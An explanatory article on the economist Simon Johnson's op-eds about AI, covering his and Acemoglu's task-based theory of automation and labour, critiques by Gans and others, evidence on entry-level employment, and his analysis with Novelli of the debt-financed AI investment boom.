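# Simon Johnson's op-eds on AI and the economy, 2023 to 2026

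## Who is Simon Johnson, and what has he written about AI for the press?

Simon Johnson is a British economist who works on institutions, finance and technology. He holds a chair in entrepreneurship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Sloan School of Management and co-directs MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work. He was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2007-08, as the financial crisis began. In 2024 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with his MIT colleague Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. He also wrote *13 Bankers*, a bestseller about the financial crisis, with James Kwak, and spent four years on the board of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, according to his profile at The Hamilton Project, a policy programme of the Brookings Institution.

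Johnson has also written about AI for newspapers and magazines since February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He asks who gains and who loses when firms adopt AI, whether investment in it will earn a return, and what governments should do about the companies that build it.

### The columns

Most of these pieces are syndicated columns. Project Syndicate, a non-profit organisation based in Prague, edits each essay, has it translated, and distributes it to newspapers around the world. Each paper chooses when to print it and may change the headline, so a search for Johnson's columns turns up many more titles and dates than essays. His first AI column was *What's wrong with ChatGPT?* (2023), written with Acemoglu. The Nepali news site Ratopati, which reprinted it after the Nobel announcement, gives its original date as 6 February 2023. The magazine Diplomatic Courier ran it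 on 12 February, and Stol, a news site in South Tyrol, published it in German as *Was gegen ChatGPT spricht* (2023), roughly "the case against ChatGPT".

The main pieces on AI, each counted once, are these:

- 6 February 2023: "What's Wrong with ChatGPT?", with Acemoglu, for Project Syndicate. They fault companies for using AI mainly to cut labour costs.
- 9 June 2023, by the listing of the MIT Stone Center: "Big Tech Is Bad. Big A.I. Will Be Worse.", with Acemoglu, in *The New York Times*. In it, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) warn against leaving AI to Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet.
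- June 2023: *Will Democracies Stand Up to Big Brother?*, with Acemoglu and Sylvia Barmack, for Project Syndicate. They call for international standards on AI surveillance.
- 25 October 2023: *Choosing AI's Impact on the Future of Work*, with Acemoglu, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. It belongs to a series on making technology work for workers, which the Ford Foundation co-sponsored.
- December 2023: "Rebalancing AI", with Acemoglu, in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*. They argue that AI should complement human labour, a point that Thomas Edsall took up in *The New York Times* in 2026, as the MIT Stone Center records.
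- 23 April 2024: *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, with Acemoglu, for Project Syndicate. They look for lessons in David Ricardo, the economist who watched the British Industrial Revolution happen.
- May 2024: "Human Capital for the Age of Generative AI", with Eric Hazan, for Project Syndicate. They want more investment in skills and in moving workers to new jobs.
- December 2025: a column on the AI investment boom, with Piero Novelli, for Project Syndicate. The Ethiopian weekly Addis Fortune printed it on 6 December. It starts from Charles Kindleberger's 1978 history of financial manias.

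Johnson wrote all eight columns with a co-author, six of them with Acemoglu, so it is hard to tell the two men's views of AI apart from the columns alone. The two pieces without Acemoglu differ in focus. The one with Hazan is about retraining. Johnson wrote the other with Novelli, who chairs the supervisory board of the stock exchange group Euronext, according to Arab News. In it, Johnson returns to how financial booms go wrong, the subject he knew before AI.

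In Aghion and Johnson's *Why Is Europe's Economy Falling Short?* (2026), published on Project Syndicate on 10 June, Johnson interviewed Philippe Aghion, a fellow Nobel laureate, about European innovation, the race for AI between America and China, and Aghion's case for keeping AI out of classrooms. The piece is more a conversation than a column, and the opinions in it are mostly Aghion's.

A minority of Johnson's columns are about AI. Many of the others are about banks, crypto, tariffs and Ukraine. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Stories by Simon Johnson for Project Syndicate* lists fourteen columns from September 2021 to September 2025, none of which opens with AI. The paper ran a column by Johnson on military help for Ukraine two days after the date of the ChatGPT column.

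### The theory behind them

Johnson's AI columns rely on a theory that he and Acemoglu set out at length elsewhere, mainly in their book *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who gained from new technology over the past thousand years. Fortune (2026) traces the underlying economics to Acemoglu's earlier work with the economist Pascual Restrepo on how automation can displace labour and also create work.

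The theory treats production as a list of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. Demand falls because workers lose the task. But the product also gets cheaper to make, so the firm may sell more of it and need more people for the remaining tasks. The second effect does not necessarily outweigh the first. New tasks, meaning work that did not exist before the technology and that requires people, add to the demand for labour directly.

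Total wages equal output multiplied by the share of output that goes to workers. In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 and gives workers 60% of it, wages are 60. If automation raises output to 110 but cuts the workers' share to 50%, wages fall to 55. In this theory, automation by itself can therefore make a country richer and its workers poorer, even when markets work properly. If new tasks then bring the workers' share back up to 58%, with output still at 110, wages rise to almost 64.

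The danger is greatest when the machine is only slightly better than the person. Acemoglu calls this "so-so technology". *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (MIT News, 2023), an article on the book, gives the example of supermarket self-checkout, which adds little to productivity and shifts the cashier's work onto the customer. It fully displaces the cashier but saves little, so it generates hardly any extra business to create jobs elsewhere.

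The same software can have opposite effects in a call centre. Suppose a centre has 100 agents who each spend six hours a day on the phone. Each day they take 3,000 routine calls, such as password resets, at six minutes each, and 1,000 hard ones, such as disputed bills, at 18 minutes each. That makes 600 hours of work, split evenly between the two kinds of call.

In the first version, the manager buys a system that answers every routine call. Service gets cheaper, the company opens the line at night, and calls of both kinds rise by a fifth. The agents now have 1,200 hard calls, which take 360 hours and require 60 people. The centre handles 20% more calls with 40% fewer agents. If the system is poor and one in ten routine callers gives up on it and spends ten angry minutes with an agent, the centre must keep ten more people. MIT News describes this kind of AI customer line, which leaves callers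 to vent at the first human they reach. Thirty agents still lose their jobs, and the company gains less.

In the second version, the manager gives the software to the agents. It finds the account history and suggests the next step, so a routine call takes four minutes. If nothing else changes, this also eliminates jobs, because the work falls to 500 hours, enough for about 83 people. The outcome depends on how the manager uses the time saved. Suppose the agents, guided by the software, start using phone calls to fix faults that used to go unrepaired, 480 a day at 20 minutes each. That adds 160 hours, so the centre needs 110 agents, who are doing more skilled work than before.

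In "Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence", a paper published with The Hamilton Project in February 2026, Acemoglu, Johnson and their MIT colleague David Autor argue that a tool that makes workers faster is not automatically good for them. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?*, 2026). They sort technologies into five types by their effect on workers and, according to MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*, find that only the type that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker. The other four can help or hurt workers depending on circumstances. As an example of pro-worker AI, MIT Sloan describes a system that flags hazards and suggests next steps to a data centre technician, who can then take on more complex jobs.

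A manager choosing between the two versions of the call centre may replace agents because the saving shows up in next year's accounts, while retraining them and inventing a new service takes longer and may fail. Acemoglu and Johnson think the choice also depends on who has the power to influence it. Their history includes many productivity gains that workers did not share. By their account, peasants in medieval England grew no richer between 1100 and 1300, even as the country built cathedrals. Johnson told MIT News that workers in the Industrial Revolution struggled for a hundred years to get any share of the gains from textiles and railways. In the United States, by contrast, growth was fast and its gains were widely spread in the three decades after the Second World War. Johnson attributes this to automation that came with new tasks and to "sufficient countervailing power in society", meaning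 the unions, regulators, courts and rival firms that limit what large companies can do. The book also describes a feedback loop in which the people who profit from a technology gain political influence and use it to keep the technology on the same course.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, calls the book's argument about institutions and power its most interesting contribution, but says Acemoglu and Johnson are wrong about AI. These views are compatible because the theory does not itself predict what AI will do. It would fit either a wave of lay-offs or a boom in new kinds of work. To predict which is coming, Johnson needs evidence about what companies are building and buying, and he has lately sounded gloomy about that. In an interview with Kandy Wong (2026), *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*, he said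 it was too early to be sure, but that the likely default was for AI to replace many people in routine jobs.

### Two posts with the British government

The UK government also named Johnson one of three AI ambassadors in *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, a press release of 20 November 2025. The job was to encourage public services and businesses to use AI, and Johnson said he would work on "accelerating adoption while ensuring the benefits are broadly shared". The role was for two days a year until 21 November 2026, according to *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Ian Murray (2025).

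His other post is more substantial. On 8 June 2026 the UK government announced that Johnson would chair a new AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology run jointly. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the institute will collect data on how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth in Britain, and will model where the economy might go. Its task is to give ministers better evidence, but ministers still set policy. A director and a chief economist will lead its day-to-day work.

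Its research plan uses Johnson's vocabulary. The prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), lists "the conditions for pro-worker AI" among the priority questions, along with the division of income between capital and labour. It also acknowledges that evidence of AI's effect on the productivity of firms, or of whole economies, is still limited, and that most current estimates only measure which tasks AI might be able to do. On the same day, the government opened a prize, led by Johnson, for organisations that use AI to help workers adapt or to create new jobs. The UK government's announcement, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, also stated the aim of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. That aim is compatible with Johnson's theory, but the theory is not about the speed of adoption, which was fast at both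 call centres.

The institute has a joint statement of collaboration with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Johnson and Acemoglu had warned *New York Times* readers about two of these companies three years earlier. The collaboration has a practical purpose, since only the companies can see at scale who uses their systems and for which tasks. In the statement, they promise partnerships and "insights", partly by building on data they have already published, but they don't commit to handing over any particular records. Another 33 organisations, from Rolls-Royce to the British Chambers of Commerce, signed up to share information on how they use AI at work.

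## What do the columns say AI will do to workers?

In most of his columns, Johnson says that AI could make workers more valuable but that companies are using it to do without them. The columns differ in how bad he expects the result to be and whom he blames, and his first on AI is the gloomiest.

### "What's Wrong with ChatGPT?"

In a column that Diplomatic Courier reprinted, Acemoglu and Johnson warn that ChatGPT and similar programs could be a disaster for workers, customers and investors.

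Workers lose because AI can now do jobs that need good communication skills, and those jobs tend to pay well. Acemoglu and Johnson write that cleaners, drivers and some other manual workers will be fine, "but everyone else should be afraid." Companies will also hire fewer beginners, so fewer people will get to start a career.

Chatbots can answer routine questions, but customers seldom call customer service with those. Someone with a burst pipe in the basement wants a competent person who can send help, and instead gets "an eloquent but ultimately useless chatbot".

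Acemoglu and Johnson expect that cutting jobs and holding down wages will prove self-defeating, and that investors will eventually lose too. A company could instead train its staff, give them better tools and sell a better service. Executives choose the cost-cutting strategy because analysts and consultants recommend it and because Wall Street compares each company with rivals that are doing the same.

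Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that a company with useless chatbots will lose its customers to a company with good staff. They argue that few newcomers can build an airline, a hospital or a grocery chain, and that the existing firms have enough market power to choose whatever technology suits them. They also say that nobody is creating the software a challenger would need to make its workers better at their jobs, because AI investment goes first to automation.

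The point about barriers to entry is convincing for airlines and hospitals, but less so for an online shop whose customers can easily switch. The claim about missing tools was too sweeping even in 2023, when programmers were already using GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant that Gans credits with raising their productivity by up to 50%.

### The Henry Ford argument

At the end of the column, Acemoglu and Johnson write that Henry Ford understood mass production was pointless if ordinary people could not afford the cars. They argue that today's executives are using AI to cut the wages that American companies depend on for sales.

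This argument fails when applied to one firm. In January 1914 Ford raised the minimum pay of most of his workers from about $2.34 to $5 a day, and according to a popular story he did it so that they could buy his cars. The company expected the raise to cost $10 million that year. If the workers had spent all of that money on Fords, the company would have got back about $3.1 million, given its profit rate of 31% of sales. Its workers were also too few to be much of a market. In 1913 the company employed about 13,600 people and made 248,307 cars.

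These figures come from *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (1986), in which Raff and Summers looked for a better explanation of the raise. An efficiency wage is above the market rate but pays for itself through better work. In 1913 Ford hired more than 50,000 men to keep those 13,600 jobs filled, an annual turnover of 370%, and on an average day a tenth of the workforce stayed away. Turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915.

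Lower turnover explains only a small part of Ford's pay-off, though economists often cite it as the reason for the raise. New men learned the work quickly, so replacing workers was cheap, and Raff and Summers estimate that lower turnover recovered only about 6% of the cost of the raise. Effort mattered more, as foremen sped up the assembly lines and men earning double the going rate did not want to lose their jobs. Productivity rose by 40% to 70%. In a later paper, *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988), Raff abandoned efficiency wages as the explanation and argued that Ford shared its profits because workers might otherwise act collectively. That account fits Johnson's theory of countervailing power better than the column's own explanation does.

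Acemoglu and Johnson also present Ford as a pioneer of technology that complements people, but the record is mixed. The company grew from 450 employees in 1908 to about 14,000 in 1913, so the new methods created jobs. But they also replaced much of the skill of the foremen and mechanics, who made up about two-thirds of the workforce in 1910, with simple, repetitive operations. A student who worked there some years later reported that most jobs took five to ten minutes to master. Ford's factory created new tasks, but it would fit Johnson's 2026 definition of pro-worker technology poorly because it made the mechanics' skills less valuable.

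The argument is much stronger when applied to the whole economy, because workers spend most of their wages at firms other than their employer. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this. Suppose that a worker costs 100 and AI can do the same task for 30, so each replacement saves the firm 70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay elsewhere. Each lay-off therefore costs the industry 35 in sales. If there are ten equal firms, the one that made the cut loses only 3.5, and its rivals lose the rest.

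If the cost of fitting AI into the work rises evenly from zero for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest, each firm automates about 66% of its tasks. At that point, the cost of automating one more task equals the firm's own net saving of 66.5. If the ten firms could make a binding agreement, they would stop at 35% and all earn higher profits. No firm will stop there alone, because it would pay more in wages and still lose sales as a result of its rivals' lay-offs.

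So Acemoglu and Johnson have a point about spending power, though executives need not have the "tunnel vision" their column describes. In the model, executives foresee the damage and still make the cuts. Acemoglu and Johnson also blame weak competition for bad service, but in the model more competitors mean more lay-offs. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss of sales. These results depend on displaced workers not recovering all their income. If they soon found equally good jobs, the trap would disappear.

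### Ricardo and the handloom weavers

The April 2024 column "History Already Tells Us the Future of AI" is about whether displaced workers find such jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson recount that David Ricardo at first assured the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

He had good evidence for this in the cotton industry. From the 1770s, machines took over spinning, which made yarn cheap and cloth easier to sell. People still wove the cloth by hand, so weaving became a well-paid trade for several hundred thousand men, including many former spinners. Then factory owners brought in steam-powered looms. One loom could outproduce 10 to 20 handweavers working at home, according to Knowable Magazine, and the factories needed few people to run them. Handloom weavers' family earnings in two Lancashire towns halved in the five years from 1814.

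In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his main book and conceded that if machines could do all the work of labour, there would be no demand for labour. Hundreds of thousands of weavers stayed in the trade while their wages fell by more than half. Those who did find factory work gave up working at home and setting their own hours for long shifts under strict discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson say the British economy did not create enough other well-paid jobs until the railways began to grow rapidly in the 1830s.

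The two machines affected workers differently because mechanical spinning left a bottleneck that required human labor, and the power loom did not. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that machines are not inherently good or bad for workers, and that much depends on who decides how to use them. A few factory owners made that decision in Ricardo's time, and the two economists think an even smaller group of technology executives is making it now. In Britain, changing the outcome for workers took democratic reform and legal trade unions.

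The textile industry's history shows that the wait for new work can outlast a working life, though one industry's history cannot establish whether AI will affect workers as the power loom did or as the spinning machine did. The weavers' good years lasted about a generation, until inventors mechanised weaving too. People who now check or sell what AI produces may have less time. Johnson told Enda Curran of Bloomberg News in April 2026 that electricity needed 35 years to have its full effect because companies had to build new factories, and that he does not expect AI to take nearly as long.

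### The milder column with Eric Hazan

A few weeks after the Ricardo column, Johnson and Eric Hazan of the consultancy McKinsey published *Human capital for the age of generative AI* in Project Syndicate. They also begin with handloom weavers and expect a shock, but they think most people will get through it by changing jobs.

Johnson and Hazan take their numbers from McKinsey's research arm. In a scenario of moderate automation, machines could take over up to 30% of current working hours in industrialised countries by 2030. Up to 12 million people in Europe could change occupation within six years, or 0.8% of workers a year. That is twice the rate before the pandemic, though below the 1.2% reached during it. The American total is also close to 12 million, but 1.2% of workers there were already changing occupation each year. Johnson and Hazan expect fewer jobs in offices, factories and customer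 service, and more in health care, clean energy and research.

Johnson and Hazan warn that employers may have more well-paid openings than qualified people to fill them, while a growing number of people compete for the remaining badly paid jobs. They therefore want companies to be open about the skills they lack, and governments to make retraining easy and encourage employers to teach their workers new skills instead of replacing them.

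In 2023, Acemoglu and Johnson described executives who were obsessed with cutting staff. In this column, Johnson and Hazan describe executives who worry about skill shortages and believe that they must retrain their workers. They rely on a McKinsey survey of more than 1,100 executives, but what executives tell a consultancy about training is weak evidence of what they will pay for. Johnson's remedy has also changed, from redirecting the technology to taking it largely as given and retraining workers.

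Retraining also requires knowing which skills will last. The executives in the survey asked for advanced IT and data skills, critical thinking and creativity. Two years later, Johnson told Curran about computer science students who had heard since age four that coding would get them a job. He said employers were now turning them away because AI wrote better code.

### Johnson's view in 2026

By then Johnson's view was again closer to that of the 2023 column. He told Curran that he expected "a net loss of good jobs" on the current path and that the outlook was getting darker, though companies and governments could still change course. He thought many people would fall out of the middle of the labour market into worse work, but he did not expect mass unemployment. His example was Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which replaces drivers and then pays a gig worker $20 to close a stuck car door.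 In 2023 he and Acemoglu had included drivers in their short list of people who would keep their jobs.

In the July interview in which he called the replacement of routine workers the likely default, Johnson told Wong that early-career white-collar workers were at risk, along with people in compliance and information processing. He said banks would still need people to look after wealthy clients, but AI could already handle much of the rest, including customer service.

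Johnson also signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy of 13 July 2026, as Reuters reported in *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026). The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. The signatories warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and that large-scale job losses are among the risks. They call for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people.

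The statement's goal is Johnson's, but much of his argument is missing. The signatories do not estimate how many jobs are at risk or how likely the losses are. They propose no policies, as Poets&Quants (2026) pointed out, and do not mention unions, market power or the choices of the companies that build AI. Senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed it. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the wide support to the vague wording, so Johnson's signature reveals less about his views than either interview does.

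John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers were being told to act before they had any idea what they were doing, Axios reported. He wrote that he was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. His example is awkward, since steam-powered looms impoverished the weavers in Johnson's column. But his worry about ignorant regulation is fair, and the statement contains no answer to it.

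### Joshua Gans's objection

Gans accepts that companies can choose between replacing workers and making them more productive. But he disputes two assumptions he sees behind Acemoglu and Johnson's pessimism in *Power and Progress*: that AI offers only small productivity gains for now, and that managers who adopt it take a short-term view of what workers contribute.

On productivity, Gans points to programmers' gains and to medical uses of AI that reduce errors. He adds that reorganising a business around AI is hard, so firms will do it only where the benefit is large. On short-sighted managers, he takes an example from the book. AI experts had advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, yet demand for radiologists has grown since 2016. He infers that employers can tell when they still need people.

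Gans was right about the technology, and his first point has become stronger since 2023. The best reply to him accepts both points. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms automate more than is good for them or their workers even when AI is very productive and every manager is far-sighted, and better AI makes the excess larger. A firm also counts a wage it no longer pays as a gain, whatever happens to the person who earned it, so Gans's observation that firms adopt AI only where it is profitable does not settle the matter either.

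The two sides disagreed less about jobs than the title of Gans's review suggests. Gans also expected employment in remote customer service to fall fairly fast, and he shares the worry about who holds power. By October 2026, when he and Acemoglu debated AI again, Acemoglu readily granted that current models have "impressive capabilities", and they were arguing about whether to restrict AI's uses in advance or deal with the harms as they appear (Gans, 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*).

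### The 2023 predictions against the evidence

The most detailed evidence on entry-level work comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which they updated in August. They used monthly payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for American employers, and followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, divided them into five groups, and compared employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

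| Workers in the sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three less exposed groups | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | about −11% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed groups | about +10% |

Young people hold 89 jobs in exposed occupations for every 100 they held in 2022. That is 19% fewer than the 110 they would hold if their employment had grown like that of their peers. The gap was 15% a year earlier. It arose because employers hired fewer young people, since those already in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than others. Base pay barely changed.

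Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps the worker, based on data about how people use Anthropic's Claude. Young people's employment fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for older workers. This is the study's best support for Johnson, whose theory depends on that distinction.

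Whether AI caused the decline is less certain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured its effect. Critics have blamed higher interest rates, over-hiring by technology companies and a job market with little hiring or firing, as Fortune (2026) reported. The gap hardly changes when the researchers allow for interest rates or leave out computer occupations. Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Young workers' employment fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points further once the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but AI could also be the cause, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed occupations had also been losing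 ground since mid-2020, after a pandemic boom, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

The 2023 column's prediction of fewer entry-level openings therefore looks right so far, though the cause is still in dispute. The evidence on customer service is narrower. According to TIME (2025), the first edition of the study found a marked fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in customer service and software engineering, but we can infer little from this about their older colleagues. Acemoglu and Johnson's warning that nearly everyone outside manual work should be afraid has not come true. Employment in the most exposed occupations is higher than when they wrote it.

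Their "useless chatbot" is an outdated description of what AI can do. Jason Furman was a junior economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in the 1990s and later chaired it under Barack Obama. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that AI under senior direction could now do 95% of that junior job, including data analysis, memos and draft speeches. He thinks complaints about invented facts are barely relevant to current systems. Customers can still encounter a useless chatbot in late 2026, but often because the company has not allowed it to issue a refund or send a plumber.

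In the 2023 column, better AI helps customers but makes things worse for beginners. Furman thinks AI could not do his later job as chair, which was largely meetings, testimony and persuasion. But he learned to do that job in a junior post that AI could now mostly fill.

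## Does Johnson think the AI investment boom will pay off?

Johnson thinks the AI boom could leave something useful behind, but he does not promise that investors will get their money back. In 2023 he and Acemoglu warned that investors would eventually lose. He returned to the question in December 2025 with Piero Novelli. *AI speculative boom* (Johnson and Novelli, 2025) starts from Kindleberger's history, *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, and divides booms into those that built something useful, such as the 19th-century railways, and those that did not, such as the Dutch tulip mania and American subprime mortgages.

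A boom can be useful and still ruin its investors. About a quarter of the railways in the United States and Britain ended in receivership, according to The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble*. Johnson and Novelli accept that AI investors will make mistakes too. They expect most of the gains and losses on shares to go to people who are already wealthy. To judge whether the boom will be useful, they ask whether it involves real investment, whether it is financed by debt, and how people will use the technology.

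### Real investment

The AI boom is clearly more than a run-up in asset prices, because companies are building data centres and filling them with computers. Johnson and Novelli think this could raise productivity, though the data centres also use a lot of electricity and water.

The test is weak. America also built millions of houses before the 2008 crisis, and many buyers could not afford them. Data centres will earn a return only if customers pay enough to use them.

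### Debt, chips and Hyperion

Debt makes a bust more dangerous because a borrower who cannot repay may bring down the lender too. Johnson and Novelli call the evidence on AI "decidedly mixed". The biggest companies had enough cash flow to cover what they had already spent, but some technology companies were financing their own customers.

Suppose a chipmaker lends a young cloud company $10 billion, and the company spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although the money was its own. If the cloud company fails, the chipmaker loses both the loan and a customer. A guarantee can have a similar effect. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover as much as $105 billion at an Ohio data-centre campus, where OpenAI is to pay rent, if the tenant becomes insolvent or stops paying.

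Chips are also poor collateral, because they lose value as faster ones come out. Suppose a fund lends $80 million against $100 million of chips, the borrower repays $16 million a year, and the chips lose 40% of their value each year. After two years the borrower owes $48 million, but the chips are worth only $36 million. If the borrower defaults, the fund might have to sell them for even less, since defaults are most likely when demand for computing is weak and other owners are selling. By contrast, the fibre-optic cable that companies laid in the dot-com boom still works, as Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Bubble’s Shaky Math* (2025) points out.

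Johnson and Novelli's main example of new borrowing is Hyperion, Meta's data centre in Louisiana. In autumn 2025 Meta closed the largest private capital deal to date, putting $27 billion into a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that holds an asset and its debt. This can keep the debt off Meta's balance sheet, but Meta still carries much of the risk. As Cape Fear Advisors explain, it pays rent and guarantees what the buildings will be worth at the end of the lease. Meta has recorded no liability for that guarantee because it does not expect to pay.

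Johnson and Novelli cite estimates that companies will invest $3 trillion to $7 trillion in AI infrastructure over five years. They expect private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets) to supply about $800 billion over two to three years. If both amounts are spread evenly, annual investment would be $600 billion to $1.4 trillion, and annual private credit would be $267 billion to $400 billion. Private credit would then cover 19% to 67% of the investment, or about a third at the midpoint of both ranges.

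### Savings without new sales

Johnson and Novelli suggest that how companies use AI may matter most. The senior executives they spoke to at large companies in traditional industries all expected significant savings from AI, but almost none could confidently name a new source of revenue. Johnson and Novelli think that banks will save on document processing, fraud detection and compliance, and that industrial companies will employ fewer clerks.

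This is suggestive, but it comes from conversations, not a survey. Johnson and Novelli do not say how many executives they spoke to or what they asked. Large, established companies are also a poor place to look for new lines of business, many of which come from start-ups. In 1994, a year before Amazon opened its online shop, department store executives would probably have had little to say about selling on the internet.

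Richard Murphy, a British accountant and tax campaigner, drew a much gloomier conclusion from the finding on his blog, Tax Research UK, in January 2026. He argued that if executives can promise only efficiencies, the only sure result is that they will cut staff. He expected the bubble to burst, a recession to follow, and chips, electricity and water to become more expensive. He thought Johnson and Novelli should have called for a halt.

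Murphy is wrong to treat cost savings as no gain. A company that produces the same goods with fewer hours of work has raised its productivity, and the people it no longer needs can produce something else. Some savings also don't come from wages. For example, a bank that catches more fraud loses less money.

Whether the whole economy gains depends on what happens to those people. Johnson and Novelli say that living standards and public finances will improve if those people quickly find productive and preferably well-paid jobs. They argue that the railway boom had this effect in countries where ordinary people could start companies, learn skills and join trade unions. Johnson and Novelli give no evidence that people will find jobs quickly this time, and Murphy doubts it, partly because so much AI investment may crowd out investment elsewhere.

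Customers' savings could also repay the investors, but the savings would have to be enormous. The table below illustrates this with assumed figures. Suppliers recover their investment over six years, without interest or profit, and spend a third of their revenue on running costs. Customers pay suppliers half of what they save and nothing else.

| Illustration | $3 trillion invested | $7 trillion invested |
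|---|---|---|
| Investment to recover each year | $500 billion | $1.17 trillion |
| Revenue suppliers need each year | $750 billion | $1.75 trillion |
| Savings customers need each year | $1.5 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| Equivalent in jobs costing $100,000 a year | 15 million | 35 million |

The real requirement may be lower, because some revenue does not depend on business savings. For example, people pay for chatbots for their own use, and Meta and Google use AI to sell advertising. But investors also want a profit, which would raise the requirement.

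### Why Johnson says not to wait

Despite these doubts, Johnson and Novelli conclude that "no country, company or citizen anywhere will benefit from sitting on the sidelines". Murphy complained that this did not follow from the rest of the column. The conclusion makes more sense if readers distinguish adopting AI from investing in it. A 19th-century merchant could profit from sending goods by rail even if the railway's shareholders lost everything.

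Johnson and Novelli argue that people build skills by using AI, and that its inventors and owners influence the technical rules and ethical principles everyone else has to live with. American companies are scaling up AI with few guardrails, so those who wait may have to accept whatever these companies choose.

The advice is in tension with Johnson's earlier complaint that AI money goes mainly to automation. If most AI products replace workers, buying them early puts more money into automation. To avoid this, Johnson proposes adopting AI for other purposes, such as better public services and more good jobs, while protecting privacy and children. A government could do this because it is a large customer and can write conditions into its contracts. A single company has less reason to, since in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model it gains from replacing workers even when the industry as a whole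 loses.

The claim that nobody benefits from waiting is also too strong. A company that waited until late 2026 missed a year of practice, but it could then buy much better AI and copy what had worked for others.

### The boom a year later

Spending has already reached the range in Johnson and Novelli's column. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. That total includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out every other company. Bloomberg's analysts expect a wider group of cloud companies to spend nearly $4.5 trillion on AI infrastructure over three years, 董 reports in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*. That is nearly $1.5 trillion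 a year, more than the top of Johnson and Novelli's range.

Companies are also borrowing much more. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that, according to the Federal Reserve, strong cash flow had limited the big cloud companies' need to issue debt until 2026. In *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites Fed figures showing that by October companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt rose from less than 6% of new investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies to about 31%. In *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania* (2026), Raghuram Rajan, Johnson's predecessor as chief economist of the IMF, also pointed to the growing use of debt when he questioned the market's euphoria.

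The richest companies can still pay for most of their spending themselves. EconoTimes cites an estimate that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued between $228 billion and $296 billion of bonds in 2026, less than half of what the first four alone planned to spend. Weaker borrowers are under more strain. Some data-centre developers pay as much as 7.2% on investment-grade bonds, and investors sold off the cloud company CoreWeave's bonds in October, according to 董. The rating agency S&P had cut Oracle to BBB-, one step above junk, in July, as 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026) reported.

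Private credit seems to have grown more slowly than Johnson and Novelli expected. Goldman Sachs counted nearly $200 billion of private-market data-centre deals between early 2025 and July 2026, 中财网 reports. That is about $130 billion a year, roughly half the low end of the range in the column. The comparison is rough because the count covers only data-centre deals. Private loans are also hard to track, and even the Fed's total leaves out some private placements.

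Public bond markets have supplied much of the money instead, but private lenders and banks still carry risk. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier parts of data-centre developers' debt. Lichtenberg reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit and utilities.

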